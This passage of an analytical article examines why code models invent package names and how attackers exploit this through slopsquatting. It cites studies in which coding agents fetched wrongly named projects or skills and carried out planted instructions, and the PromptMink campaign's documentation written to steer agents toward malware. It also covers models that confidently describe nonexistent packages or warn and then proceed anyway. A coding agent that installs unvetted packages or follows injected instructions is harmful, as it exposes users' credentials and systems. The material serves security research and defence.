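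This is good evidence that the features help cause refusals, at least in that model. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added signal also had to be about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a feature for known names suppresses the refusal. It therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

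The mechanism can also fail without intervention. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the recognition may still suppress the refusal, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### From people's names to package names

Neither study tested packages, so the idea that the same signals affect package names is an inference. Invented package names tend to contain familiar words. For example, `dotenv-vault-lite` does not exist, but `dotenv` is a very popular npm package. If the familiar part activates the known-name features, the model may answer as though it had learned about the whole package. API hallucinations fit the pattern even better, because a model that recognises Azure's package but never learned the function it needs is in much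 the same position as one that recognises a person's name but knows nothing else about them.

"Turquoise Submarine" counts against the simplest version of this idea, because the model's features marked it as unknown even though both words are common and the title is one word away from a famous one. But packages come in families much more often than songs do. `pytest-cov` and `pytest-mock` are both real add-ons for the testing tool pytest, so a new ending on a familiar name is weaker evidence that a package doesn't exist.

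Most requests for code don't name an obscure package. A request for a program that extracts tables from a PDF, for example, contains no unfamiliar name that could trigger a refusal. The invented name appears only when the model writes it, and by then the model has already begun its answer. In a separate experiment, Anthropic tricked Claude into starting to give dangerous instructions and found that pressure to keep the text coherent made it finish the sentence before refusing. Something similar could happen halfway through an install command, though this is speculation.

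### Rewards for guessing

Developers train models to decline some questions, and Ferrando and colleagues note that they did so for both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models favor answering over declining.

These tests usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented content.

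One of the nine is SWE-bench, which gives models problems from real software projects and runs the projects' tests on their fixes. A fix that depends on a nonexistent package would normally fail, so SWE-bench does not reward inventing packages. But a model also scores zero if it answers that it doesn't know of a suitable package, so guessing can't lower its score.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that each test should state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

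```
expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
```

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table applies the formula to two package names, one a weak guess and the other nearly certain. "I don't know" scores zero in every column.

| Chance that the name is right | Usual grading | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

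With the usual grading, the model should give both names. With either threshold, it should give only the second.

Human ratings can add to the pressure to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. This could make a model less likely to contradict a developer who asks for a package that doesn't exist.

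The argument about incentives is convincing, but it does not show how much of the problem incentives cause. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that later training also reduces some errors, including common misconceptions. A direct test would be to train the same model under both kinds of grading and compare how often each version invents packages.

Changing the instructions after training does not seem to be enough either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

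### Requests for tools that do not exist

Dasu and colleagues measured how often models decline when they should. They wrote 270 impossible programming requests and 91 solvable ones that differ from them by a small edit. The requests cover Python, JavaScript, Rust, Go, Java and C++.

Some of the impossible requests contradict a mathematical result, such as by asking for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly using a fixed amount of memory. Others refer to a made-up package, function or compiler option. A smaller group includes misspelled package names and altered versions of textbook problems.

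Seventeen open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) answered each request once. They ranged from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters and produced 6,137 answers in total. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers using a note that explained why each request was impossible. Its judgments matched human labels on 94% of 138 sampled answers.

The judge counted an answer as a hallucination if it warned that a package might not exist but used it anyway. Correcting a misspelled name and using the real package counted as a correct answer.

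On the impossible requests, 54% of the answers were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The other 15% were sound answers, such as those that corrected a misspelling. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they were not refusing requests just because they looked difficult.

The hallucination rate depended heavily on what the request planted:

| Planted name | All 17 models | Five largest models |
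|---|---:|---:|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI package | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

The user supplied the false name in every case in the table, so these are not everyday error rates. Dasu and colleagues also built the requests from templates, collected only one answer to each, and tested no closed models, such as Claude or GPT-5.

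The order of the languages is uncertain, because the npm figure rests on only twelve requests and the Rust figure on ten.

#### Misspelled names

When the request misspelled the name of a real package, only 14% of answers were hallucinations. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary.

The low rate on misspellings has a simpler explanation. A misspelled popular name closely resembles the correct one, and models tend to replace unlikely text with similar but more likely text. This tendency led GPT-4 to a wrong answer in the cipher test, but with a misspelling it produces the right name, even if the model doesn't notice anything wrong with the request. It helps less with a made-up name such as `dotenv-vault-lite`, which may have no obvious correct version.

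#### Size and reasoning

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but only somewhat better at recognising nonexistent tools:

| Model size | Theoretically impossible tasks | All nonexistent tools and features | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

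The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, used the nonexistent package in all 22 of the npm and Rust requests.

The comparison is flawed because the smallest models were also the oldest, and the models with up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form that stores each weight less precisely. The two gpt-oss models are a better comparison because OpenAI released them together and trained them in a similar way, although they also differ in compression. The model with about 120 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 20 billion on impossible tasks (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent tools (80% against 79%).

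The difference is probably because textbooks and papers state which tasks are impossible, but hardly any text states that a particular package does not exist. A model has to infer this from never having seen the name, and the name of a real but obscure package may be just as unfamiliar. If a model refused every unfamiliar name, it would also refuse some packages that niche tasks need. The solvable requests don't measure how often this happens, because they don't specifically test obscure packages.

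One model, the 428-billion-parameter reasoning model MiniMax-M3, did much better on nonexistent tools. Its rate was 31% on all nonexistent tools and features and 50% on npm packages and Rust crates. On 28 of its 361 requests, eight of them solvable, it reasoned for so long that it never answered. It finished 23 of those 28 when given eight times the token limit.

Reasoning alone doesn't explain its success. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, another reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of all the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size but doesn't reason before answering, did so on 37%.

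#### Phrasing

Dasu and colleagues also varied the wording around each task. The rate was highest when the user asked for a short example "for our internal docs" (64%) or described modernising a service (63%). It was lowest when the user asked a quick question (44%) or claimed to be learning the language (43%). Mentioning a deadline gave a rate of 52%, and mentioning a tech lead gave 56%.

One possible reason is that a routine request implies that somebody has already chosen the package, while a question allows for the answer that it doesn't exist. If so, a coding agent that gets its tasks from a company's issue tracker may be more likely to accept a false package name than a chatbot asked for advice.

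The size of the effect is uncertain. Each task appeared with only one wording, so each wording was tested on different tasks. The wordings ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but the 21-point gap between the internal documentation wording and the two question wordings has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points.

Differences between requests explained more of the variation in results (34%) than differences between models did (15%). Ten of the twelve npm requests made at least 16 of the 17 models hallucinate, so switching to a better open model would have helped little with those requests.

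#### Confident and hedged answers

The model gave no warning in 66% of the hallucinations. In another 19%, it said that the tool might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In most of the rest, it solved a different task without saying so.

The confident answers often included the kind of detail found in convincing documentation. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the request for `dotenv-vault-lite` with an install command, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 described the nonexistent `@secure-io/sanitize` as a lightweight library from Microsoft, which gives a developer less reason to check who published the package.

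Warnings were less common for nonexistent tools than for other inventions. The published counts imply that about 13% of answers whose code installed, imported or called something nonexistent included a warning, compared with about 25% of answers whose code would run but whose text or comments made a false claim. Both figures are rough estimates because the judge's label for the type of hallucination matched the human label only 67% of the time.

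The models that hallucinated least gave warnings more often. The three best models included a warning in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, two of the oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later to act on it. That is plausible, but the trend across all 17 models was weak, and comparing different models at one point in time cannot show how any of them learned.

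### Judging a name and writing it

Some models can recognise many invented package names when asked about them directly. Spracklen and colleagues randomly sampled real and invented package names from models' answers and asked four models, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo classified about 90% of the names correctly, and GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek 6.7B each classified more than 75% correctly. CodeLlama 7B did worse because it labelled most names valid.

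The models may have a general sense of which package names are real. This would fit the familiarity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found. Spracklen and colleagues suggest instead that the models implicitly understand their own patterns of error, but this is less likely because the models judged names from other models about as well as their own. GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher on other models' names, and GPT-3.5 slightly higher on its own.

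A model can write a name that it would call invalid if asked, partly because writing a name and judging one are different tasks. When a model is asked about a name, it is given the complete name and only has to say whether it is real. When it writes code, it only has to find a likely next token at each step, as in the `tabula` example, and nothing requires it to check the finished name.

Kalai and colleagues make a related argument that writing a valid answer is harder for a base model than judging a single candidate, because the model has to avoid every invalid answer it might give. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge answers. The rates from the package test can't be used in this formula, because the theorem compares valid answers with random errors, while the test used names that models had actually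 invented.

The consequences also differ, because a model that answers "no" to a question about a package has completed the task, while one that declines to name a package in the middle of a program has left the program unfinished and would get no credit from the usual tests. Noticing a problem doesn't always stop a model from writing the code. In the hedged answers in Dasu and colleagues' study, the models stated the problem and then wrote the code anyway.

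A model can also answer a question despite having some internal signal that its answer is likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that the chat model Gemma 2B had answered instead of declining, and found a feature that partly separated the right answers from the wrong ones before the model had written them. Using this feature to tell a random right answer from a random wrong one would work about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

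Asking a model directly whether it knows something doesn't always get an accurate answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. CodeLlama's tendency to call packages valid looks like the same bias.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* describes the problem as an unreliable boundary between valid and invented names, not simply a lack of knowledge. This is a fair description of a model that lists both in the same answer. But a model that is 90% accurate would still cause trouble if it rejected every name it judged invalid. Suppose it names 1,000 packages, 40 of them invented, and judges 90% of each kind correctly:

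| | Invented names | Real names | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judged invalid | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Judged valid | 4 | 864 | 868 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

It would catch 36 of the 40 inventions but also reject 96 real packages, so nearly three-quarters of the names it rejected would be real. This is one reason to expect only modest gains from asking models to check their own answers.

A model would probably wrongly reject many obscure packages, since it is least likely to recognise their names. It could replace a rejected package with another that does the same job if the task is popular, but for a niche task it might reject the only package that works.

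## Which gaps attackers can profit from

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if people ask for the tool, models answer with that exact name, and somebody installs the package without checking it. Models probably invent more names for obscure tools, but few people ask for those tools. Attackers can profit most when many people want a tool but models get its package name wrong, either because the tool is new or because the package has an unexpected name.

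### How many installs a name can bring

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers an invented name and does not need to contact the victim. A model later writes that name in an install command, which a developer or coding agent then runs.

The expected number of installs is a product:

```
installs = requests × chance of that exact name × chance of an unchecked install
```

The first factor, requests, is the number of times in a given period people ask models for something that needs the tool. The second factor counts only the name the attacker registered, since other wrong names don't benefit the attacker. The third is the chance that a person or agent who receives the name installs the package without finding out who published it.

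The figures below are made up.

| | Obscure tool | Newly popular tool | Long-established favourite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests a month | 40 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of that exact name | 30% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance of an unchecked install | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Installs a month | 2.4 | 400 | 10 |

The model is three times as likely to give the attacker's name for the obscure tool as for the new one, but the new tool brings 167 times as many installs. Even if the model gave the attacker's name every time someone asked for the obscure tool, the attacker would get only eight installs a month, because so few people ask for it. The number of requests can differ between tools by a factor of thousands. The long-established favourite has the most requests, but models get its name right too often for an attacker to gain much.

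A malicious package for an obscure tool might go unreported for longer. But at 2.4 installs a month, it would take almost 14 years to get as many installs as one for the newly popular tool would get in a month.

Attackers could also register many obscure names at once. Uploading a package is free, and according to Churilov, a survey of invented names as large as the 2026 study takes about $1,160 in model fees. But not every invented name is available. Churilov sent an early list of the names that all five models invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. PyPI's team replied that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names, and Socket found that they could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Registry rules or existing owners blocked the others.

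The formula gives every install the same value, but some are worth more to an attacker than others. For example, a tool with a few hundred users may still attract an attacker if those users hold a lot of cryptocurrency.

For most developers of niche software, an invented name is more likely to waste time than to lead to a malware infection. They can expect to see more invented names than other developers, but attackers have less reason to register those names, so the install command will usually fail.

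### Trending projects and skills

Spira and colleagues looked for targets that were in high demand but that models lacked information about. They chose projects trending on GitHub because many people would be asking agents to fetch them and models nearly always gave the wrong owner. Models almost never made this mistake with long-popular projects.

Most of the wrong answers would have been useless to an attacker. Only 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects gave an address whose owner's name was free to register, and the share ranged from 2.8% to 58% between projects. Most of the other wrong answers named an existing user or organisation, whose account an attacker would have to break into. These percentages overstate the second factor in the formula, because they combine all the free addresses, and an attacker would have to register each one separately.

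The researchers then tested the whole attack on another trending project, which had about 25,000 stars. They registered a wrong address that models often gave for it and put a harmless copy of the project there. According to their ethics statement, they added malicious instructions only after downloading the copy to their own test machine. They tested six coding assistants, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The assistants fetched the wrong project and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the type of instruction.

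This supports half of the formula's prediction. Among popular projects, new ones gave attackers far more opportunity than old ones. Spira and colleagues did not test obscure projects or count how many people ask agents to fetch trending ones, so the comparison between obscure and newly popular tools remains untested.

#### Popular skills with unexpected names

Spira and colleagues also tested skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, that give an agent a new ability. ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal assistant OpenClaw and similar programs, lists more than 56,000 skills. The researchers asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials, it chose a name that nobody had registered.

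One of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installs. In 40 attempts with four models, OpenClaw never chose the right skill, and 38 times it chose the same unregistered name.

These errors seem to come from ClawHub's installation guide and naming rather than from thin coverage. In some cases the assistant dropped a word from the skill's name. Spira and colleagues attribute this to the guide, which the assistant reads before each install and which repeats one of the dropped words so often that the model seems to treat it as filler. In other cases, ClawHub showed users one title and registered the skill under quite a different name. `tabula-py` has the same kind of mismatch, which is as possible in a popular tool as in an obscure one.

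The researchers picked most of these skills because their names were likely to cause errors, so the error rate of 127 out of 140 is not typical of ClawHub. When they added malicious instructions to a private copy of a skill on their own machine, three assistants fetched the skill and carried out the instructions in 40% to 100% of trials.

ClawHub replied that registering a name is not enough to carry out the attack, because it scans uploads and blocks malicious ones. The harmless copies could not test those scans. Spira and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite other work in which researchers easily got past such scanners, and a count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

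Several companies said the problem fell outside their security programmes. GitHub answered that people are meant to be able to create repositories under any available name, and that the risk comes from how models and agents behave. Anthropic excluded hallucinations from the programme that received the report, and noted that other companies make the assistants. Google filed a bug with its product team, and ClawHub said it was considering reserving the riskiest names.

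### Harmless packages planted by researchers

Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing AI models, offered a popular command-line tool that users ran by typing `huggingface-cli`. The tool came in a package called `huggingface_hub`, but models told people to install `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist. In an early demonstration outside the laboratory, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under that name. According to the security company Aikido, it received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

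Models probably did not cause all of those downloads. Somebody who knew the command could have guessed the package name without a model, and others may have followed Alibaba's instructions. The result still shows how much traffic one wrong name can attract when the tool is popular.

A demonstration from August 2026 used names that agents read in documentation. Many websites now publish files called `llms.txt` or `llms-full.txt`, which describe the site in a form AI agents can easily use. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers at a startup examined 8,265 such files on 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Files on 120 of the sites, about 2%, pointed to unregistered packages or web domains.

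The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that, when run, only contacted the researchers' server and recorded which program had started the installation. The first response from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and startups. The programs that started the installations included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

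It is not clear how many of the missing names were invented. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists hallucinated documentation as one possible cause, along with human error and renamed or abandoned packages. The study is better evidence about the third factor in the formula, since agents inside large companies followed instructions in a company's documentation and installed packages from unknown publishers.

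### Names registered to keep attackers out

Other researchers register unclaimed names mainly so that attackers can't use them. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes 128 names that appeared in npx commands in documentation and scripts but had no package on npm. The npx program downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. It asks for confirmation first, but the prompt doesn't show who published the package.

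Eriksen, who works for Aikido, claimed 14 of the names in July 2025 and the rest by January 2026. Together, the names received 121,539 downloads in seven months, and three of them accounted for 79% of the total. The most downloaded, with 48,356 downloads, was `openapi-generator-cli`, the command for a widely used tool whose package is called `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`.

Most of these names probably came from people's mistakes, but the download counts show that demand for them is uneven. How often a name appears in public files is a poor guide to how often people run it. Eriksen found `styleguidist` in 246 npm packages and `openapi-generator-cli` in only 23, yet `openapi-generator-cli` had 60 times as many downloads.

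The figures exaggerate the differences somewhat, because the names claimed in January had only a few weeks to collect downloads. The figures also include automatic downloads by security scanners, usually 60 to 100 for each new version, and build servers may run the same command many times. The number of downloads is therefore larger than the number of people or machines an attacker could have reached.

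#### The case of `react-codeshift`

The name `react-codeshift`, from the same research, almost certainly did come from a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces it to 47 skills written by a language model and added to a public GitHub repository on 17 October 2025. At least two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run the package, which did not exist. Its name combines those of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

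By the time Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, it had spread to 237 repositories. None was a major project, and most were direct copies of the original repository. One user had copied the skill into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day, a normal number from scanners, and then between one and four a day for the next five days. Downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero, so Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skill's instructions. That is likely, although download counts don't show whether an agent or a person ran the command.

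Downloads totaled 12 over those five days, while `openapi-generator-cli` had nearly 4,000 in one week of the same month. An invented name can spread to hundreds of repositories and still be worth little to an attacker if hardly anyone uses those repositories.

### How copied names reach later models and agents

When somebody copies an invented name into a public file, later agents can pick it up by reading the file. An agent that reads the `react-codeshift` skill will run the command in it even if its model would never have produced the name from memory. The same is true of Alibaba's instructions and any `llms.txt` file with a wrong package name. Training a model to recall names better would not solve this.

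The files can also become dangerous without anyone changing them, because once an attacker registers the name, every copy of the command leads to the attacker's package.

Copied names may also end up in the training data of later models. If that data includes 237 repositories containing `react-codeshift`, the name appears in it more often than many real but obscure packages do. A model trained on it could then produce the invented name much as it produces a real one, along with some description of what the tool is supposed to do.

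This effect is limited because nearly all the copies of `react-codeshift` have the same wording, and models learn a fact better when its wording varies. Model developers also commonly remove duplicate text before training. But articles that warn about an invented name add new wordings, and a model may learn the name better than the warning. No published study appears to have measured how often models learn invented names this way.

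For a niche tool, a few copied files could have a large effect. A wrong name in 30 copied projects might easily outnumber the correct one if the real package appears in only four places, but not if the package is popular and has thousands of mentions.

### Malware

Among packages registered under names that models invent, confirmed malware is much rarer than researchers' test packages. Churilov found one case of malware among the names from the 2026 study. After the models had invented an npm package name, somebody registered it and uploaded malware, which npm later removed.

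Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) describes another malicious npm package. Models give its name in place of the name of a real plugin for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code. The name is a shortened form of the plugin's name, of the kind ESLint users write in their settings files, so the attacker may have been counting on people's mistakes as much as on models'.

It can also be hard to tell an attack from research. OpenSourceMalware analysed at least seven npm packages, published in June 2026, that imitated the names of AI companies and collected information about the machines that installed them. The packages had about 20,000 downloads, and their publisher appeared to be the founder of a cybersecurity startup.

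#### Documentation written to steer models

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a much larger malware campaign that did not depend on invented names. The security company ReversingLabs attributes it to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mainly aimed at people who write cryptocurrency software.

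The bait packages offered functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, but each one depended on many well-known packages and a few malicious ones. The malicious ones searched the machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Later versions could also copy whole projects and give the attackers remote access.

This arrangement helped the campaign survive. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers republished its code under a new name that day, then updated a bait package to use it. The bait package stayed on npm and kept whatever reputation it had built.

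The attackers also wrote documentation praising how well each package did its job. Pezo suggests that the real audience may have been coding agents, which look for a package whose description fits their task. Attackers can test a description on the same models their victims use, which is much easier than testing it on human victims.

Pezo found two cases in which agents used the bait. In January 2026, an agent on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages, wrote that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. On 28 February, a code change that listed Claude Opus as co-author added the same package to an automated trading program, exposing the user's cryptocurrency wallets to the attackers.

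These cases show that the method can work on agents. Pezo also writes that the packages fooled agents more successfully than they fooled people, but two cases are too few to support that, especially without a count of human victims.

PromptMink changes how the second factor in the formula works. The attackers could publish a real package and make it look like the best choice, so they did not have to predict which wrong name a model would produce. This could work particularly well in niche areas. If a model has not learned of any package for the task, it has to rely on descriptions it finds, and there may be few legitimate packages to compete with the attackers' package. Niche areas get fewer requests, but each victim may be worth more, as with developers who hold cryptocurrency.

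Instructions that an agent reads can have a similar effect. Vaughan (2026) describes Dependency Steering, a research demonstration by Liu and colleagues in which a malicious skill file influences which package a model picks.

### How often invented names get registered

Churilov provides the best data on what happens to names after models invent them. Of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented in April 2026, people had registered 25 (1.1%) by 7 November.

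| What the registered name contained | Number |
|---|---:|
| A package with files, contents not inspected | 22 |
| A notice from npm in place of removed malware | 1 |
| An empty package | 2 |

Only one of the 25 packages is known to have carried malware. The 22 that Churilov did not inspect may include more, or they may all be harmless. Developers publish new packages constantly, and a developer could easily choose the same sensible name as a model. Churilov did not compare the invented names with equally plausible names that no model had produced, so the 1.1% is not evidence that anyone chose a name because models invent it.

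The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once carried malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had already replaced the malware with placeholders. Outsiders can't register these names while the placeholders remain. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist. Churilov considers names with a malware history natural targets for slopsquatting, but this applies mainly to any of the ten that PyPI would let someone register again.

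The malware history also doesn't show that attackers took the names from models. The models may instead have learned the names from the malicious packages or from reports about them. Attackers and models may also have arrived at the same names independently, since both tend to produce names that resemble those of popular packages.

#### An accidental experiment

Publishing a list of invented names could help attackers, and a mistake allowed Churilov to test this. On 30 April 2026, one day after Churilov privately reported the names that all five models had invented, the list became public in the study's online files, where it stayed until 7 November.

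After corrections, the published list contained 104 invented names. Churilov compared them with 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. The main test used only names that could be matched between the two groups by registry, length and how often the models produced them. People had registered none of the 87 published names in this test and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

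Churilov therefore detected no effect from publishing the names, but the test could have missed quite a large one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for the published names to 2.5 points higher. If 1% of names would have been registered anyway, an increase of 2.5 points would more than triple the rate. Churilov calculated that the test could reliably detect an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

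There are also reasons to expect few registrations even if publishing the list encouraged attackers. The archived copy had only 20 downloads, and one other GitHub user copied the files, so few attackers may have seen the list. Many of the names were also unavailable. If outsiders could register only the 41 Python names and 12 npm names that PyPI and Socket identified, at most 53 of the 104 published names were open to attackers.

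Churilov also printed 13 of the 104 names in earlier versions of the paper, where more people would have seen them. Somebody registered an empty package under one of those 13 names, but nobody registered any of the 91 that appeared only in the leaked list. One registration is too few to show whether printing the names made a difference.

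## Supplying the missing knowledge through search, documentation and registry checks

Models correct most of their mistakes about rare tools when given the right information, but getting it to them is difficult. Agents often don't look for it, the source may leave out obscure tools, and a registry can confirm that a package exists but not that it is the right one.

### Web search

Spira and colleagues asked Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that runs in the terminal, to download five GitHub projects by name. They used three models and up to nine wordings of the request. The table covers the 1,381 runs that produced a usable address.

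| | Right address | Wrong address |
|---|---:|---:|
| Searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The models chose when to search, so this was not a controlled comparison. But they almost never named the right owner from memory, so the searches probably explain nearly all of the difference.

#### Why agents skip the search

The models skipped the search in 32% of these runs. A model can write a plausible address for a project even when it lacks the owner's name, and nothing about that address shows that it needs checking.

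The wording of the request greatly changed how often the models searched, and in opposite directions. When asked to "clone" a project (download a copy), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 searched in at least 94% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever did. When asked to print a command for cloning the project librepods, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs, Gemini in 10% and GPT-5.2 in none. A model can print a command without using any tools, which may explain why Gemini and GPT-5.2 searched less, but not why Sonnet searched more.

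Search rates and accuracy also depend on the application. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in only about 15% of runs on ten recent projects, and every correct address came from a run with a search. In Cursor CLI, four of six models searched in 59–99% of runs on the same projects and got 1.5–8% of addresses wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no mistakes. Some of the gap may come from the models, since Cursor CLI ran newer versions of Gemini. Still, an application could require a search before every download instead of leaving the choice to the model.

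#### Names that searches confuse

Searching worked badly when a project shared its name with something else. When asked to clone `antigravity-manager`, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time but still gave the wrong address in 55% of runs. Gemini CLI searched for a project called Kronos eight times and never found the right address.

All the projects in these tests were popular, so the web had plenty of pages about them. An obscure tool has fewer, and a better-known project with a similar name can easily outrank it in search results. The success rate for niche tools is therefore probably lower than 93.4%. A search can also lead to a file that repeats an invented name, such as the copied instructions to run `react-codeshift`.

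### Documentation for rare functions

Jain and colleagues tested whether documentation helps models call cloud functions correctly. The model first wrote a call from memory. A search program then found documentation for functions with similar names and added it to the prompt, and the model tried again.

When the search always found the right function, adding only its name and arguments to the prompt raised StarCoder2 3B's share of valid calls from 41.8% to 86.8%. This took about 53 tokens. The name alone raised the share to 52.7%, so the model also needed the arguments. The full documentation did slightly better, at 88.8%, but used 685 tokens.

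This is strong evidence that missing knowledge caused most of the errors. But the test was very easy, because the model could almost copy the answer.

#### Why documentation can hurt

A real search sometimes finds the wrong page. To measure the effect, Jain and colleagues set their search program to return one page, which was the right one half the time. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid.

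| GPT-4o | Common functions | Middle group | Rare functions | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From memory | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always adding documentation | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Adding it only when needed | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

With documentation always added, GPT-4o got about half the calls right in every group. That is close to how often the search program supplied the right page, so GPT-4o seems to have followed the page even when it was wrong. Wrong pages did more harm on common functions, which GPT-4o could otherwise call correctly from memory, than on rare ones, which it usually got wrong without documentation.

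StarCoder2 3B showed the same pattern. Documentation helped with rare functions even when the search was often wrong, but for common functions the search had to be right more than 80% of the time for the model to do as well as it did without documentation.

#### When to look something up

Jain and colleagues therefore add documentation only if the model's first attempt meets one of two conditions:

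- The function it names is not in an index of real functions.
- The model gave at least one token in the function's name a probability below 0.8.

The second condition uses the lowest token probability instead of the average because one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. If a model gives the three tokens of a name probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.41, the lowest is 0.41, so the program looks up the documentation.

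With this rule, GPT-4o used documentation for 3% of common functions and 51% of rare ones. It did better in every group than from memory. For rare functions, the rule also worked better than always looking up the documentation, probably because it left alone some calls that GPT-4o already had right.

The index catches invented functions but misses real functions that do something other than what the code needs. The probability check can catch some of those, but only if the model gives them a low enough probability to trigger a lookup. In the earlier `tabula` example, the model gave the wrong package name a probability of 76%, so the same rule would only just have triggered a lookup, and a slightly higher probability would not have triggered one.

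#### Private code

Documentation can also cover a company's private code. Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* describes De-Hallucinator, a tool by Eghbali and Pradel that uses a model's attempt, including any invented names, to find relevant real functions in the project. It adds those functions to the prompt and lets the model try again. This can work because an invented name often shares words with the real one. For example, the invented `get_latest_upgrade_details` shares the word "upgrade" with the Azure function the model should have used.

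Pradel also worked on RepairAgent, an agent that can search a project's code while fixing bugs. According to Pradel, this search helps with hallucinations too. Neither method can find a function that the project's code and documentation don't contain.

### Lists of real packages

Spracklen and colleagues tested three remedies for invented packages on two small models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that were invented.

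| Remedy | DeepSeek | CodeLlama |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieving real packages | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

For the retrieval test, Llama 2 wrote questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help answer. This produced 65,000 statements, each linking a package to a kind of task. For each request, a search program added the five closest statements to the model's prompt. CodeLlama's rate of invented packages fell by about half and DeepSeek's by a quarter.

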